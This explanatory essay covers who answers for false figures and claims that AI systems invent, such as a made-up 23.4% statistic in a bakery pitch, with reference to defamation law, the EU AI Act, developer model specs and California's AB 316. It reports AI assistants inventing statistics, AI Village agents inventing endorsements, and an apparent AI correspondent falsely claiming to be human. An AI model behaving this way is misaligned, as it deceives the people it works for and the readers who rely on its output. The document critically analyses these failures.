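Suppose the owner puts the 23.4% in the op-ed urging the city to help bakeries donate unsold bread. American law doesn't require an author to have evidence for a statistic in a political argument. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and declined to exclude false statements in general from free speech protection.

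Defamation law protects people and companies from damaging falsehoods, so it might cover a made-up lawsuit against Deloitte but not a made-up percentage about bakeries in general. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over criticism of their official conduct has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

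A sentence can change category when it is reused. If Crumb later pays to send the op-ed to bakeries with a link to subscribe, a regulator could treat it as advertising. The owner would then need evidence that the law didn't require for the newspaper version.

Because so little law applies to political writing, readers depend more on the publisher. A publisher can ask for the source of each figure, as some newspapers do. The Australian department could have looked up a sample of Deloitte's references before putting the report online.

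### What the EU requires publishers to disclose

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text must say so if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. *You talkin to me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as examples of such matters. Text that has gone through human review or editorial control is exempt if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

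This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes in its list of obligations now in force. The EU's July amendments to the Act have caused some confusion about the date, but they postponed a different duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the changes in the text of the law, identifies it as the Article 50(2) requirement that providers of AI systems put machine-readable marks on their output. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the other transparency duties were not postponed. The postponement applied only to systems already on the market before August, and according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft it ran until 2 December 2026.

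If Crumb operated in the EU and its agent posted an article about food-waste policy, the article would probably need a label unless the owner had reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. A sales pitch for the app probably falls outside the rule, since its purpose is to sell a product.

Neither Article 50(4) nor a newspaper's ban on AI text requires anyone to check a figure, and a reviewer can approve an unlabelled article without opening any sources. The labelling exception is still useful when a figure turns out to be false, because whoever used the exception must have accepted editorial responsibility. A publisher that uses it should record who reviewed the text, when, and which sources they opened.

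### What AI developers say about persuasive writing

A developer knows that its models invent figures and can measure roughly how often. It can reduce the rate through training, give the model search tools and warn users. But it doesn't know what happened in Crumb's four bakeries, and it can't stop the owner from sending the pitch without reading it.

Suing a developer over an invented claim can be difficult. ChatGPT once falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The journalist had soon realised that the story was false, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A case in which someone believed such a claim and published it would be different.

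OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, was introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and has five core values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that care includes doing work people can rely on. An assistant that fills a gap with an invented figure, such as 23.4%, and doesn't mention the gap falls short of both values.

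An earlier update in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters when a writer asks for a source to support a sentence already written, because such a source may not exist.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new Spec also separates harmful instructions from failures that originate with the model. An invented figure in an ordinary pitch is a failure of the model, because nobody asked for it. If the owner types "make up a survey", the instruction itself is harmful. This distinction is also a sensible way to divide the blame, with the developer taking a larger share in the first case and the user taking most of it in the second.

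Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes a *sincere assertion*, in which the speaker puts a claim forward as true, from a *performative assertion*, which both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. It states that Claude isn't lying when a user asks for a persuasive essay and the content differs from Claude's considered view, though Claude may add a note about the difference.

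Whether a statement in such an essay is performative depends on what both sides know, so the statistics aren't performative just because the rest of the essay is. The owner of Crumb knows that the enthusiasm in the pitch is written to order, but doesn't know that the 23.4% figure was invented. Similarly, everyone in court understands that a barrister can argue for a client without believing the case, but nobody thinks this allows the barrister to invent a witness.

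Even if the statistic counted as performative, that wouldn't make it acceptable. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, and its principles on avoiding harm determine which tasks Claude should help with. Under those principles, Claude shouldn't produce deceptive "artifacts", a term that includes essays and summaries. The bakeries that receive the pitch weren't part of the conversation, so they have no reason to treat the pitch's figures as a performance.

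Anthropic also holds behaviour nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour a user asked for. The invented figure is usually unrequested, since the owner asked for a compelling pitch and said nothing about a survey. The principles in the constitution's honesty section count against the figure however one classifies the essay, though the section doesn't discuss this exact case.

Some invented numbers are harmless because everyone involved knows they are made up. A designer may want dummy figures to see how a chart will look, and a teacher may want a fictional company's accounts for an exercise. The chart could mislead people if someone later copies it into a real pitch, so it's worth writing "dummy data" on the chart itself.

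OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies intend their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A writer can reasonably criticise a developer for failing to meet its own published standard, but can't treat that standard as evidence that a draft is accurate.

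### When an agent acts alone

People usually hold someone responsible only for what they could control and foresee. Suppose Crumb's agent emails 200 bakeries overnight and invents an endorsement in one message. The owner neither wrote nor saw the sentence, and the developer had never heard of Crumb. The agent chose the words, but it has no money to pay compensation, and punishing it would mean little. Each seems to have an excuse, so one might conclude that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

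The main reply is that the owner chose the goal, gave the agent an email account, decided what facts to supply and let it send messages without approval, and that these decisions led to the email. Likewise, an employer who sends out a salesperson with no training or price list doesn't choose each false promise but makes false promises likely.

The owner also can't easily claim that the problem was unforeseeable. The agents in the AI Village invented endorsements when promoting their own projects, and the organisers published what happened. Someone who now lets an agent email strangers unsupervised can predict that some of its claims will be false, even if they can't predict which ones.

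This reply is more convincing about who should correct the error and compensate for it than about who is to blame. An owner who kept a register of approved claims, reviewed the emails and still missed a false figure deserves less blame than an owner who read nothing, though both still have to write to the bakery to correct it. A developer that sold the agent as safe to leave unsupervised would share the blame, and perhaps the cost.

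In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by its *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

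AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. A Californian bakery suing Crumb over an invented endorsement would still have to prove its case, but Crumb couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had acted by itself. Air Canada's similar argument failed in British Columbia without any such statute, so AB 316 may matter most as a clear warning to companies that were planning to use that defense.

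In practice, it may be harder to find out who is behind a message. In *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information*, Miller (2026), a reporter for Australia's ABC, describes asking a crypto-game company called Aavegotchi for comment on a news story. A detailed reply from "Alex Rivera" arrived in under ten seconds. When Miller asked whether Rivera was an AI, an equally fast reply denied it and was signed "Alex (real human)". Nobody answered the phone number Rivera supplied, and an email to a supposed manager bounced.

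Miller asks how anyone can hold a fictional character to account. In this case the company's name was on the correspondence, so there was at least somebody to pursue. An agent that runs from an anonymous account might be impossible to trace. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore put a real person's name and a working address in every message, and make sure the person reads the replies.

### Correcting a published error

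Whoever published the text should start correcting it before anyone settles who was to blame, because people may be copying the figure in the meantime.

1. Stop the text from spreading. Pause the emails, advertisements or agent that use it, and take down the page or put a warning on it.
2. Save the published version, the earlier drafts and the instructions to the assistant. They may show how the figure got in and which other texts came from the same session.
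3. Check the rest of the text claim by claim. A reader found the first invented figure by chance, perhaps, and there may be others.
4. Decide whether the argument still stands without the figure. If it doesn't, withdraw the whole text.
5. Publish a dated correction in the same place as the original, and send it to everyone who received the text directly.
6. Contact any person or organisation that the text falsely quoted, cited or accused.
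7. Look for copies in slide decks, templates, partners' websites and social media posts, and ask other people to correct theirs.
8. Offer to put right any loss, for example by refunding a customer who bought the product because of the claim.

If Crumb had put its first draft online, the correction could read:

> Correction, 12 May: This page stated that independent bakeries throw away 23.4% of what they bake, and credited the figure to a 2023 report by the Northfield Food Institute. We could not find that report and have removed the sentence. We drafted the page with an AI assistant and did not check the figure before publishing it.

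The correction repeats the number so that anyone who has copied it can recognise it. "We have not been able to find that report" is more accurate than "the figure is false", because the owner knows only that the figure has no source. The last sentence mentions the assistant but makes clear that the owner should have checked.

A false accusation needs a firmer correction than a statement that no source could be found. If the academics had told Deloitte only that they couldn't find a source for the Probuild lawsuit, a reader might have thought the lawsuit was real but poorly documented. Deloitte had never audited Probuild, so the correction had to state that the accusation was false.
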